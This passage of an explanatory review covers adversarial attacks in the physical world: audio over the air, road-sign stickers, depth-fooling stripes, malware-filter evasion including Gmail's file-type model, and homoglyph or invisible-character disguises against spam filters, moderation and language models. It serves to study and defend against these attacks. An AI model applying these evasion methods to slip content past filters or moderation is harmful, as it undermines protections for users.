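Echoes distort an adversarial change because they weaken some frequencies and strengthen others. Suppose part of the change is a 1,000 Hz tone, and one echo travels 17 cm further than the direct sound and arrives at half its strength. The echo is half a cycle late, so it cancels half of the tone. At 2,000 Hz the same echo is a full cycle late and makes the tone 50% stronger. Moving the microphone a few centimetres changes both results. The spoken words are distorted in the same way, but recognisers can learn to tolerate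 this, and that training does not protect the faint adversarial pattern. *ClearMask* (2025) notes that developers improve recognition by adding simulated echo to training recordings.

An attacker can respond by looking for a change that works in many rooms at once. If t stands for the effect of one room, f for the recogniser and y for the wanted sentence, Qin and colleagues minimised

E over rooms t of [loss(f(t(x + δ)), y)].

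Qin and colleagues searched for changes using 1,000 simulated rooms and tested them in 100 others, but did not test them in real rooms. Changes designed only for audio files never worked in the test rooms. Changes designed for simulated rooms worked more than 60% of the time, but listeners heard noise in all of them. Adding the masking penalty lowered success to about 50%, and listeners still heard noise in 83% of the recordings, compared with 6% of the unaltered ones.

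*Imperio* (2019) reports successful attacks from several metres away, even when the microphone picked up only reflected sound. The targets were hybrid recognisers, which combine a neural network with an older statistical model. Simulated rooms worked better than measured ones for finding the changes to the audio, so the attacker did not need to visit the room first. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) uses 615 recorded room responses to try to stop automatic systems from transcribing people's private speech.

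Attacks on speech recognisers still face a trade-off between working when played aloud in a room and going unnoticed. Protopopov (2026) writes in *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* that people can typically detect over-the-air attacks by ear, and examines how making the attacks less noticeable affects how well they work. Olivier and Raj altered only digital files in their tests on Whisper. They wrote in 2022 that their attacks could not yet work over the air while people speak, but that methods other researchers had developed for playback might extend to Whisper.

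### From a printed page to a camera

Printing a picture and photographing it is the visual equivalent of playback. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) did this with an office printer and a phone, then gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3, an image classifier. They computed the changes without accounting for the printer or the camera. The table shows results for 102 randomly chosen images per method, with a limit of 16/255. The last column is the share of the original errors that printing and photographing corrected.

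| How they computed the change | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of the printouts | Errors undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Many small steps away from the right class | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Many small steps toward the least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on photographs of unaltered images was between 71% and 80%. The attack that worked best on image files worked worst on photographs of printed images, because its many small steps find a finer pattern that depends on exact pixel values, and the camera blurs that pattern. In separate tests, changing the brightness or contrast undid few errors, while blur, noise and JPEG compression could undo 80–90% of the errors caused by multi-step methods. Extra steps likewise made the attacks on ResNet-50 transfer less well.

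Qin and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had yet made a completely imperceptible adversarial image that worked in the physical world. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) came much closer by including the printer and the camera in the search. With the limit on pixel changes set between 2/255 and 16/255, the classifier's accuracy on the photographs fell to zero in many cases. The experiment used only six images, printed on a flat page, so the results may not hold for a sign seen from a moving car or in the rain.

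### Stickers that look like graffiti

An attacker can pass off visible marks on a road sign as vandalism, since drivers often see graffiti on signs and ignore it. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) used this idea in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* to design black and white stickers for a stop sign. They computed the pattern from many views of the sign, much as Qin and colleagues used many rooms, and confined it to the sign's surface because an attacker cannot control the background.

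Their classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 stationary tests, each at a different combination of distance and angle. In a video from a car approaching at up to 20 mph, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. However, the researchers had built the classifier, had full access to it, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. With partly random cropping, the classifier's rate of giving the chosen wrong label fell to about 70%, and its rate of giving any wrong label was about 90%.

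A car has to find a sign before it can classify it, as *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) objected. Eykholt and colleagues answered that an improved version of their method had since fooled a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial system, using altered speed-limit signs.

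Attacks succeeded much less often in the broadest test of commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, and computed the stickers on public models because the cars' software is secret. Of 30 combinations of attack, model, sign and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked in all three trials, both on the stop sign and against the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% reported in the original papers for attacks transferred to other models.

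Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. In three of the four cars, a sign that was visible for one second stayed in memory for at least a minute, until the car had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it. If an attack works 90% of the time at each of ten independent moments, the car misses the sign 35% of the time. Memory also helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign. A fake that fools the car 10% of the time at each of the ten moments would register 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from 50–90% to at most 6.6%, even with white-box access.

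Memory cannot explain the differences between the cars, though, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that the stickers fooled had it. Part of the low success rate is probably due to stickers computed on one model often failing to transfer to another. The tests also took place in bright sunshine at 5 mph, which gives a car more chances to detect a sign than it would have in traffic.

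### Stripes and distance

Some cars and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and the shift is larger for nearer objects:

distance = (focal length × gap between the cameras) / shift

With two cameras 12 cm apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object that shifts 10 pixels between the two images is 12 metres away. The system finds the shift by looking for the same patch in both images. If the object has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, a patch matches equally well at a shift of 20 pixels, which would put the object at 6 metres.

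The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a checkerboard-like pattern that researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected onto the back of a vehicle. The pattern made part of it appear close enough to an autonomous car's perception system to trigger a response such as braking. The pattern was plainly visible, and a person would still have judged the distance correctly. The researchers found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. The September announcement gives no error sizes or success rates.

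Repeating a pattern is not always enough to distort a distance estimate. In *DepthVanish* (2025), a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres from the cameras, and the system estimated 7.1 metres. The researchers had to optimise the pattern's structure to get a strong effect. Other visible changes can also work. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) reports missed obstacles and faulty path planning when a camouflage texture blends an object into the background. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), the researchers optimised scratch patterns on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and engraved them on real lens covers. In a daytime test with a real car as the target, the scratches shifted the estimated distance by 10.7% at one angle.

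The stripes also fool depth algorithms that don't use machine learning, so neither non-robust features nor superposition can be the whole explanation. The images themselves are ambiguous, so Rampazzi's team changed the traditional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid the wrong match. The team also modified the AI models to respond differently to these patterns, instead of only training them on more examples. Fences have stripes too, so a car can make this mistake without an attacker, and the flaw is worth fixing even if real attackers prefer simpler methods.

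## Do small changes defeat malware and spam filters in use?

Malware and spam filters face real opponents, so they are a good place to check whether adversarial changes matter outside the laboratory. Malware is software written to steal data, extort money or do other harm. It succeeds if it runs, whatever its file looks like, because nobody looks at the bytes of an email attachment. The stickers on the stop sign, by contrast, had to pass for graffiti because drivers look at signs too. A spam text has to reach a phone and make sense to the person who reads it.

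### A file only has to run

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, by Milad Nasr and colleagues, points out that human judgement, the test used for altered photographs, makes no sense as a test for malware. A file either does something malicious or it doesn't. Malware authors already make many variants of one program by encrypting it or rewriting its code in equivalent ways. Changing 100 bytes is no more conspicuous than changing ten. For example, an HTML comment doesn't appear on the web page, so a reader can't tell how much of it has changed.

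An attacker who changes a malware file must keep it working. *EGAMA-RC* (2026), a paper on malware analysis, gives this as the main difference from images. Changing one byte of a program can stop it from running, whereas making one pixel slightly brighter leaves a photograph intact. The number of changed bytes is a rough guide to how easily a model goes wrong, and it helps in comparing defences. But a perturbation budget based on that number doesn't describe any limit that an attacker has to respect.

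Research on evading malware detectors is about as old as the term "adversarial example". In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used gradients to get malicious PDF files past several widely used types of classifier. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) reviews such research on Windows, Android and Linux programs, including an early attack that learned by trial and error how to alter a file.

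The most recent comparison covers 30 detectors that judge a Windows program from its file, without running it. Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026), in *EXE-Bench*, trained them all on the same programs, dating from 2017 or earlier. They then altered malware by replacing or adding content that has no effect on how the program runs, from small edits up to whole megabytes. Some of the added content came from harmless programs, much as a spammer adds innocent words. If D(ε) is the share of altered malware that a detector still catches when the change is at most ε bytes, its robustness score is

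R = (1/ε_max) × ∫ D(ε) dε, taken from 0 to the largest change, ε_max.

A detector that caught everything up to half the largest change and nothing beyond it would score 0.5.

A detector's accuracy on ordinary files was a poor predictor of its robustness score. MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, scored 0.99 out of 1 on ordinary test files and 0.18 for robustness. ResNet18, an image classifier given each program as a greyscale image, scored 0.97 and 0.01. The most robust detector, with scores of 0.99 and 0.80, was an older kind of model, a set of decision trees that used features chosen by experts, such as the Windows functions a program imports. A network called BBDnn came close, at 0.79 for robustness, but it reads only 100 kilobytes of a file, so much of what an attacker adds may fall outside its input.

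Some of the 30 detectors use methods designed to guarantee resistance to small changes. These detectors classify many pieces or damaged copies of a file and decide by vote. Adding such a method to BBDnn lowered its robustness score to between 0.45 and 0.62, possibly because many of the pieces now contained harmless code and were classified as harmless.

In the same benchmark, the decision trees' score also fell without an attacker, from 0.99 to 0.78 on programs from 2019 to 2022, and that was the best result of the 30. The owner of a malware filter therefore has to keep retraining it even if nobody computes an adversarial example.

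### How one wrong turn weakens a filter

The most thorough check for malware is to run a program in a sealed environment and watch what it does, but this takes seconds, too long to do for every attachment in a large mail service. Filters therefore start with quick checks, usually by searching the file for signatures, which are byte patterns taken from known malware.

Nasr and colleagues, a team from Google and Google DeepMind, studied how Gmail scans attachments. After the signature check, Gmail identifies an attachment's file type and sends it to a specialised scanner, such as one for malicious PDFs or one for malicious Windows programs. Specialised scanners are faster and more accurate than general ones. Magika, a small neural network, does part of the sorting. It reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file and gives a probability for each of 113 file types. According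 to Google, Magika allowed it to send 11% more files to specialised document scanners.

Magika identifies a file's type, which determines which scanner checks the file, but it doesn't judge whether the file is malicious. If it mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the PDF goes to a scanner that checks for the wrong things, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner. Magika's developers had said openly that they had not designed it to resist attack.

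Google had also published Magika, and the public version had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so the team had white-box access. They tested seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word files, and made only changes that left the file valid. Changing 13 bytes made Magika misidentify the file type in 90% of cases, and with no limit on the number of bytes, every attempt succeeded. In an easier test on all 113 types, which ignored whether the file would still open, changing five bytes was enough to reach 90%. Magika reads only a small part of a large file, so 13 bytes are nearly 1% of its input even when the file is several megabytes.

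The 90% figure measures Magika's errors, not how much malware Gmail delivered. The team reports one demonstration against the whole system, in which Gmail delivered a malicious PDF to the team's own account. They chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it. Gmail also uses file extensions to sort files, so they had to send the PDF without its usual extension, and some recipients' computers would not have identified which program to open it with. The demonstration proves that a malicious file could get through Gmail's defenses, but one file is not enough to estimate a success rate.

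Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, measured rates for a complete filter. Antivirus companies keep their designs secret, so the researchers built their own. It checks signatures, then applies a decision-tree model to the file, and finally runs the program in an emulator and gives a record of its behaviour to a neural network. In the most thorough version, harmless programs generally go through all three stages, and the average file takes at least four seconds. Faster versions skip the emulator when the decision trees give a confident result. The most extreme version skips it if the estimated chance of malware is 3.7% or less. This version was about ten times as fast and still caught about 96% of ordinary malware, with 1% false alarms.

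The extreme version also gave attackers a shortcut, since any file that the decision trees rated harmless enough got past the whole filter. Its final stage, trained on 3,373 records instead of the 67,611 available, stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. The slow version was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker, but it too depended on secrecy, because its signatures stopped about 75% of the attacks by someone who didn't know them and about 25% of those by someone who did. None of the attacks targeted the emulator stage, so a more determined attacker might do better.

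### Gmail's defence

The obvious remedy for Gmail was to stop using the parameters that Google had published. Retraining Magika from a different random start cut the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes from 90% to 35%. But an attacker can train several models on similar files and look for a change that fools them all. As Nasr and colleagues added more models, the success rate rose back towards 90%. Changing which bytes Magika reads had the same weakness.

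They also used adversarial training to help the model withstand changes of up to ten bytes, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered inputs from 99% to 97%. Training for changes of up to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Attacks that changed more bytes than the training covered still succeeded almost every time. Even the two-point loss of accuracy would affect a great many people in a service the size of Gmail.

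The defence that Google deployed scrambles a file's bytes with a secret key, and the model learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. The scrambling is one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses ten or more. An attacker without the key can only train models on bytes scrambled differently, so a change that fools those models is much less likely to fool Gmail's. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' view that attacks transfer through patterns that both networks have learned. More rounds would also hide the patterns from Gmail's own model, whose accuracy fell as rounds were added.

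Against this defence, an attacker who had trained 512 substitute models and changed 50 bytes succeeded 20% of the time. The attacker who succeeded 90% of the time with 13 bytes had the deployed model's parameters and this one did not, so the drop can't be attributed to scrambling alone. Some of the 20% may be ordinary mistakes, since the model sometimes fails when many bytes change at random.

An attacker who stole the key and the parameters could still succeed, and one who could send a very large number of test files, like the sender in Lowd and Meek's proof, might too. Nasr and colleagues wanted Magika to stop being the weakest part of the filter. They expect the attacks in their paper to no longer work on Gmail, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

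### Spam that has to arrive

An altered text message can fool someone only if the alteration survives delivery over the phone network. Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* by sending altered messages to an Android phone and an iPhone, both as ordinary SMS and as RCS, its internet-based successor. Messages with invisible characters or homoglyphs (look-alike letters) arrived intact. A trick that reverses the order in which text appears did not survive, so Salman and colleagues did not count it as a real threat.

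They tested three phone apps, three online services and 11 spam-detection models that anyone can download. They sent the messages from a new SIM card, so that no filter could recognise the sender and only the text affected the result.

Most of the systems were poor at catching unaltered spam. The best app, Mezo, missed 8.0% of it, while VeroSMS missed 23.7% and SMS Shield missed 27.4%. Among the online services, which were designed for email or general text, SpamHunter missed 85.4% and OOPSpam missed 68.8%. Plino missed only 16.6% but flagged 65.0% of legitimate messages. The best downloadable model missed 9.4%.

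The researchers then altered a smaller sample of spam. The table shows the share that each app missed.

| App | Unaltered | One word replaced by a similar one | A space inside a word | Invisible characters | Look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mezo | 10.4% | 27.5% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 58.8% |
| SMS Shield | 21.5% | 31.4% | 48.6% | 54.8% | 57.3% |
| VeroSMS | 20.7% | 27.8% | 45.2% | 53.7% | 59.6% |

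Mezo no longer did better than the other apps. All three missed well over half of the spam when it contained look-alike letters, and adding a visible space reduced detection nearly as much as changes that readers could not see. The paper gives no such figures for the online services.

The downloadable models varied much more. One caught 99.7% of the unaltered sample but only 17.6% of the messages with invisible characters or look-alike letters. Another improved from 78.3% to 89.0% when the researchers inserted a stray letter, perhaps because odd spelling is itself a sign of spam. The starting figures need some caution because the model that caught 99.7% of this sample caught only 68.2% of the spam in the main test, a larger difference than a random sample of several hundred messages should produce.

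Milder changes may not fool a filter. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) altered a few spam messages with swapped characters, extra spaces and a polite closing phrase, all fixed in advance. Their filter's scores mostly shifted only a little, and none of the messages they show passed as legitimate. In the same study, a single gradient step cut a digit-reading network's accuracy from 98.63% to 60.20%. But they searched for harmful changes to the digits and deliberately did not do so for the messages, so the contrast is weak evidence about whether text is safer than images.

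### Training on some changes and testing on others

Spammers can switch to a new disguise, so a defence that works only against old ones is of limited use. Salman and colleagues tested this with their own filter, based on BERT, an early language model often used to classify text. Trained on a recent collection of messages, the filter missed only 1.1% of ordinary spam and caught 910 of 913 scam texts from a separate collection.

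The researchers trained one version of the filter on examples of every change in the study. They trained another on only two of the changes, extra letters and invisible characters, and tested it on the rest. The table shows how much altered spam each version missed. The five visible changes are a space inside a word, a deleted letter, two letters swapped, a letter replaced by a similar symbol, and a word replaced by a similar one.

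| Altered spam used in training | Missed, five visible changes | Missed, look-alike letters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8–5.9% | 58.7% |
| Extra letters and invisible characters only | 0.5–3.6% | 20.3% |
| All the changes | 0.5–1.3% | 0.5% |

Training on extra letters protected the filter against the other visible changes almost as well as training on those changes directly. It protected much less well against look-alike letters, where the filter missed 20.3% of messages, about forty times as many as the version trained on such letters. Salman and colleagues conclude that adversarial training on one change also protects against others in the same family, but leaves filters much less protected against changes to the underlying character codes.

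That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. The untrained filter already caught at least 94% of spam with the visible changes, so training could add little there. The large gap comes from one kind of change. Invisible characters and look-alike letters both work through character codes, yet training on invisible characters did not close the gap for look-alike letters. A "family" of changes may therefore be narrower than the researchers' label suggests, and it is hard to know in advance which changes a filter will treat as alike.

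Gmail's file-type model had a similar limit. Its adversarial training stopped helping once an attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered. For malware detectors, adversarial training may take too long to be practical. *EXE-Bench* left it out because the fastest published method had needed 5.7 days for three passes over fewer than 300,000 files, and the slowest had taken months.

### The price of a suspicious vote

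Using several different filters might catch altered spam that a single filter misses. Altered text that one model misclassifies is often classified correctly by another, particularly if the two split text into tokens differently. Salman and colleagues therefore combined several models and marked a message as spam if any one of them classified it as spam.

Adding two other models to the BERT filter helped it catch unfamiliar changes. The filter had been trained on only two kinds of change, and alone it missed 20.3% of the spam with look-alike letters. The three models together missed 11.4%, but this rose to 51.4% when at least two of them had to detect the disguise.

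If one model is enough to flag a message, a false alarm from any model becomes a false alarm for the whole filter. The table gives the results for four filters. The last column is calculated from the false-alarm rates, for 10,000 messages of which 500 are spam.

| Filter | Missed, look-alike letters | Legitimate messages flagged | False alarms in 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on all the changes | 0.5% | 0.82% | about 80 |
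| Partly trained BERT and two other models, one vote | 11.4% | 2.94% | about 280 |
| Three downloadable models, one vote | 54.8% | 0.82% | about 80 |
| Seven downloadable models, one vote | 16.6% | 13.90% | about 1,320 |

With the seven downloadable models, nearly three out of four flagged messages would be legitimate. Most of these false alarms come from one model, which flags 13.02% of legitimate messages by itself. Choosing the members carefully evidently matters more than having many of them. One well-trained filter beats all the groups on disguises that the developers already know about, so voting mainly protects against new disguises.

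Salman and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate of 11.36% for a group of seven models they trained themselves. That figure can't be right if they used the same test messages throughout. The group flags a message when any one model does, so its false-alarm rate can't exceed the sum of the seven models' separate rates, which is only about 6.4%.

Losing a real message is often worse than receiving a fake one. If a filter hides a one-time passcode, the recipient can't log in to their bank account. For such messages, the researchers recommend requiring a majority or unanimous vote to flag a message. This keeps false alarms low but gives up most of the protection against look-alike letters. But bank customers are also an obvious target for disguised scams.

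### Who would make these changes?

In the game that Dalvi and colleagues described, a spammer disguises a message only if doing so is worth the trouble. The better a filter is at catching ordinary spam, the more a spammer gains by getting around it. The apps' miss rates give an idea of the gain. Mezo would let through about 104 of 1,000 plain spam messages, but about 588 if they had look-alike letters, more than five times as many. VeroSMS would let through about 207 plain messages and 596 disguised ones, a little under three times as many. SpamHunter already misses 85% of plain spam, so a disguise is hardly worth the trouble.

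Evading spam filters appears to take less effort than it did in the early 2000s. Graham-Cumming's attack on a Bayesian email filter took thousands of extra messages for each one delivered, whereas a program can swap letters in a text message with almost no effort and no visible difference to the reader. Phone networks also check who is sending, how many messages they send and how similar those messages are. Salman and colleagues deliberately bypassed these checks, which may still protect people. Swapping letters doesn't spare a spammer the cost of replacing blocked SIM cards.

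Gmail's case also shows that the effort an attack takes can change quickly. Anyone could download Magika's parameters, which made the gradient easy to compute, but the secret key made a successful attack difficult again. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* argues that real attackers don't have white-box access to the models they face, which may be true of the intrusion detectors it studies but wasn't true of Magika. Google didn't need to remove every adversarial example for the defence to be worthwhile, which fits the view that a filter's owner should judge a defence by how much harder it makes attacks.

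Researchers carried out both studies on their own accounts and phones, and neither paper reports criminals using the same changes in a real campaign. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) raises this as a general problem with supposedly real-world cases. When academics attack a working system without malice, they show that the attack is possible, but not that anyone else would want to carry it out. The cost view predicts a lack of known criminal cases where plain spam and ordinary malware still get through often enough, but cases would also be unknown if disguised messages were arriving unnoticed.

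Filter owners also have to decide whether a defense is worth the effort. Google's scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and the company deployed it without waiting for a criminal to try the attack. Salman and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the developers of the apps and online services six months before publication, but had received no reply by publication.

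## Can text be changed without a reader noticing?

The look-alike letters that got spam past the phone apps work because a computer stores text as numbers, and a font can give two numbers the same shape. Nearly all software takes these numbers from Unicode, a standard that assigns one to each of more than 140,000 characters. The Latin letter a is 97, for example, and the Cyrillic letter а is 1072, but they look identical in most fonts.

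### The screen and the stored text

A language model receives character codes split into tokens, not the shapes a reader sees. The table shows three versions of the word "the" that look the same on a screen. The second row is only an illustration, since models split text differently. The last row comes from *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025).

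| Change to the word "the" | Codes in the stored text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116, 104, 101 | the |
| Cyrillic look-alike for the e | 116, 104, 1077 | th + look-alike |
| An invisible character after each letter | 116, ?, 104, ?, 101, ? | t + ? + h + ? + e + ? |

The first version is one of the most common tokens in English, while the others are sequences that rarely appear in a model's training data. Invisible characters have legitimate uses, such as marking where a long word may break or controlling how neighbouring letters join.

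For images, a perturbation budget limits how much the picture changes. For text, researchers usually count altered or added characters, but this count doesn't measure what a reader would notice. Text with a thousand invisible characters looks the same as text with one, and the title of the best-known paper on the subject contains a thousand.

### Four hidden changes

*Bad Characters* (2021) is the first systematic study of text changes that readers don't notice. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues tested four kinds of change. The first two are invisible characters and homoglyphs. The third uses control characters to display text in a different order from how it is stored, which Unicode needs because Hebrew and Arabic run from right to left. The fourth adds a letter followed by a backspace, so the letter is stored but not displayed.

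In one example, the screen shows a request to send money to account 1234, but the digits are stored as 4321. A program translating the sentence into French gives the account as 4321. This matches the stored text and is an error only because the person reading the screen sees a different number. A more capable translator working from the same stored text could easily make the same mistake.

Boucher and colleagues used black-box access to attack eight models, three of them commercial services, on five tasks: translating, spotting abusive comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding names and classifying emotions. For each sentence, a search program tried many combinations of changes and kept the most damaging ones. A single change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three changes made most of them useless. Homoglyphs, reordering and deletions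 cut the performance of IBM's detector of abusive comments by up to 75%. Sentences altered to fool Google's translation service also worked against Microsoft's, and vice versa, though the test used only 20 sentences.

On the task of classifying how two sentences relate, up to 80% of attempts to force a particular answer succeeded with five changes. This figure overstates the effect of the changes, because the researchers tried to force each of the three possible answers, including the right one, so about a third of the attempts would have succeeded with no change. Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, probably because their software discarded such characters before the model received the text, though the developers may not have intended this as a defence.

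Criminals were using invisible characters before researchers tested them as an attack. *Bad Characters* mentions a 2018 discussion among developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin about invisible characters in extortion emails. *Fall of Giants* (2021), which tested invisible characters against commercial text services two months before *Bad Characters* did, describes a 2018 phishing campaign that put them inside web links to get past the filters of Microsoft's Office 365. These were real attacks, unlike the altered attachments and text messages that researchers sent to their own accounts, and they did not require computing gradients.

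### Small classifiers still fail

Programs built for a single classification task remain easy to mislead. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (October 2026), Creanga and Dinu tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes, about 15 per text, let 13% of the texts escape detection. Replacing 20% reduced detection from 100% to 59%, and replacing more made no further difference. Boucher and colleagues needed far fewer changes, but they searched for the most damaging ones, whereas Creanga and Dinu replaced letters at a set rate.

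Changing the wording worked much less well than changing the codes. Creanga and Dinu had another model rewrite machine-written texts three times to sound more human, and the detector still caught 95% of them.

The detector initially caught all of the machine-written text, but it also flagged 76.3% of research abstracts written by people. With a threshold strict enough to clear all of those abstracts, it caught only 1.2% of the machine-written text. The fall to 59% was therefore measured on a single English-language detector that already tended to label formal prose as machine-written.

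The damage can be greater in other scripts. In *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026) trained five models of the same general type to classify tweets as positive or negative, then added diacritics, the small marks that show Arabic vowels. AraBERT's accuracy fell from 94% to 2%. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the changes pushed the model towards the wrong answer as well as making the text harder to read. This fits the paper's statement that its character changes were tailored to each model. MARBERT, whose training text included tweets in many dialects, fell only from 99% to 94%. When the researchers swapped letters that differ by a dot, accuracy fell to 0% for AraBERT and 86% for MARBERT.

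These changes are visible, and they can alter meaning, because different vowel marks can turn the same letters into different words and moving a dot turns one letter into another. A reader might have disagreed with the original label for some of the altered tweets, in which case the model's answer was not an error. Adversarial training raised AraBERT's accuracy on tweets with added diacritics from 2% to about 23%. The difference between AraBERT and MARBERT is much larger than that gain, and Alajmi and colleagues suggest that MARBERT is more resistant because its training text was messier.

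### Large models restore the text

Larger language models can often read text that would have defeated the systems of 2021. Zhuo and colleagues wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into a chatbot, so they put an invisible character after every letter, space and punctuation mark of school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell only from 94.4% to 88.5%, and to 70.6% with three invisible characters in each place. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, fell from 95.6% to 57.5% with one invisible character and to 2.2% with three.

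The experiment also separates the effect of splitting words from the effect of adding tokens, which the table above combines. When Zhuo and colleagues split the problems into single letters without adding anything, Qwen3-30B's accuracy, with extended reasoning switched off, fell from 94.1% to 91.4%. When they also put an invisible character after each letter, it fell to 43.4%. Most of the damage therefore came from the extra tokens between the letters. Splitting words into rare pieces did little harm, as Zheng and colleagues also found with their unusual splits.

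Models that coped with the extra characters often wrote out a clean copy of the problem first. They produced "the" as one token instead of three letters, so they were not simply skipping every second character. Zhuo and colleagues think the model recovers the meaning while processing the input and then expresses it in ordinary words. Instructing Qwen3-30B to remove the extra characters raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%.

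A model that restores text from context can also restore it wrongly. In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems*, Alexander, Juneja and colleagues (2026) first altered nearly every character of a textbook question. This made it hard for people to read, but ChatGPT and Gemini could still answer it. They then changed the problem itself. In a famous puzzle that starts with an 8-gallon jug of water, they made the jug 6 gallons and wrote the 6 with a look-alike character. A person reads "6-gallon", but Gemini solved the puzzle for eight gallons. In another case, ChatGPT wrote that a couple of symbols had not displayed correctly and then solved the standard version of the problem.

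This is the same pull towards a likely answer that McCoy and colleagues measured with ciphers, and for a textbook problem the likely answer is the number in the textbook. Altering more characters sometimes weakened the attack. For example, when the researchers replaced all four 1s in a sum with the same look-alike for 7, ChatGPT took them for π and worked through the sum consistently.

Alexander and colleagues got a wrong answer to all 69 questions they tried by repeating their attempts until they succeeded. This took fewer than two attempts per question on average and 12 at most. They name the products but not the model versions. At least one question had no altered characters, so it seems to have misled a model without any look-alike. The study therefore shows that such errors are easy to find, but it does not measure how often an ordinary look-alike digit would cause one.

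Small changes to text are a narrower weakness than they used to be. A misspelt or disguised word is easy to recover from the words around it, but a digit, a name or an account number often is not, because the sentence would still make sense with a different one.

### Readable to people, unreliable for models

Changing the characters in a text can also change how a model judges it. In *SinoGlyphBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models moderate Chinese messages. The models included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The benchmark alters characters either by splitting them into their visible parts, somewhat like writing "vv" for "w", or by replacing those parts with similar shapes from other scripts, such as Japanese. Readers notice both changes but still understand the text. Two annotators identified the original character in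 99.1% of their attempts.

The models kept 75.7% of the decisions they had got right on the original messages. Their overall accuracy fell by only 5.0 percentage points, so many wrong decisions must have become right. On a smaller, balanced part of the benchmark, the models were right about 65% of the time before any change. From that level, losing 24.3% of the correct decisions would lower accuracy by about 16 points, so corrected errors must have offset about 11 points. Much of the effect came from decisions changing in both directions on difficult cases. People found these cases difficult too, as two annotators who labelled the messages independently often disagreed.

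Even so, the share of harmful messages that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of acceptable messages that they flagged rose by 4.7. Altering the words that decided the label hurt performance more than altering the words around them. Warning the models about disguised characters barely helped, raising the share of correct decisions they kept from 76.2% to 77.6% in the text version of the harder test.

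### Text that nobody can read

Ciphers and messages written as computer codes differ from all these cases because a person sees at once that something is odd and cannot read them. Whether they count as adversarial examples depends on whose judgement the definition relies on.

Encoded messages arguably count as adversarial examples. Zaremba and colleagues define robustness over all changes that leave the right answer the same, and a reversible code is such a change because anyone who decodes the message recovers the original request. On that reading, a model that solves a sum in English but fails the same sum when it is encoded has made an error that the definition covers.

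The argument against counting unreadable text as adversarial is that there is no stable human reading to compare with the model's. The altered panda image is interesting because people still see a panda while the classifier labels it a gibbon. If neither a person nor a model can read a string, the model's failure shows only that it cannot decode that string. Wang and colleagues make this point about Chinese characters broken into so many pieces that readers struggle with them. Such strings may still mislead a model, but they reveal less about its robustness. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) puts look-alikes, invisible characters and encodings in one safety test without checking whether people can read the results, so its categories mix readable and unreadable inputs.

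The second argument seems stronger. Encoded text is better described as a test of whether a model can decode it and, if so, whether the model behaves as it would with plain text. Models have refused encoded requests less reliably than plain ones, as mismatched generalisation predicts. The Chinese messages, by contrast, do qualify as adversarial examples, because a reader can notice every altered character and still find the meaning unchanged.

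### Cleaning the text

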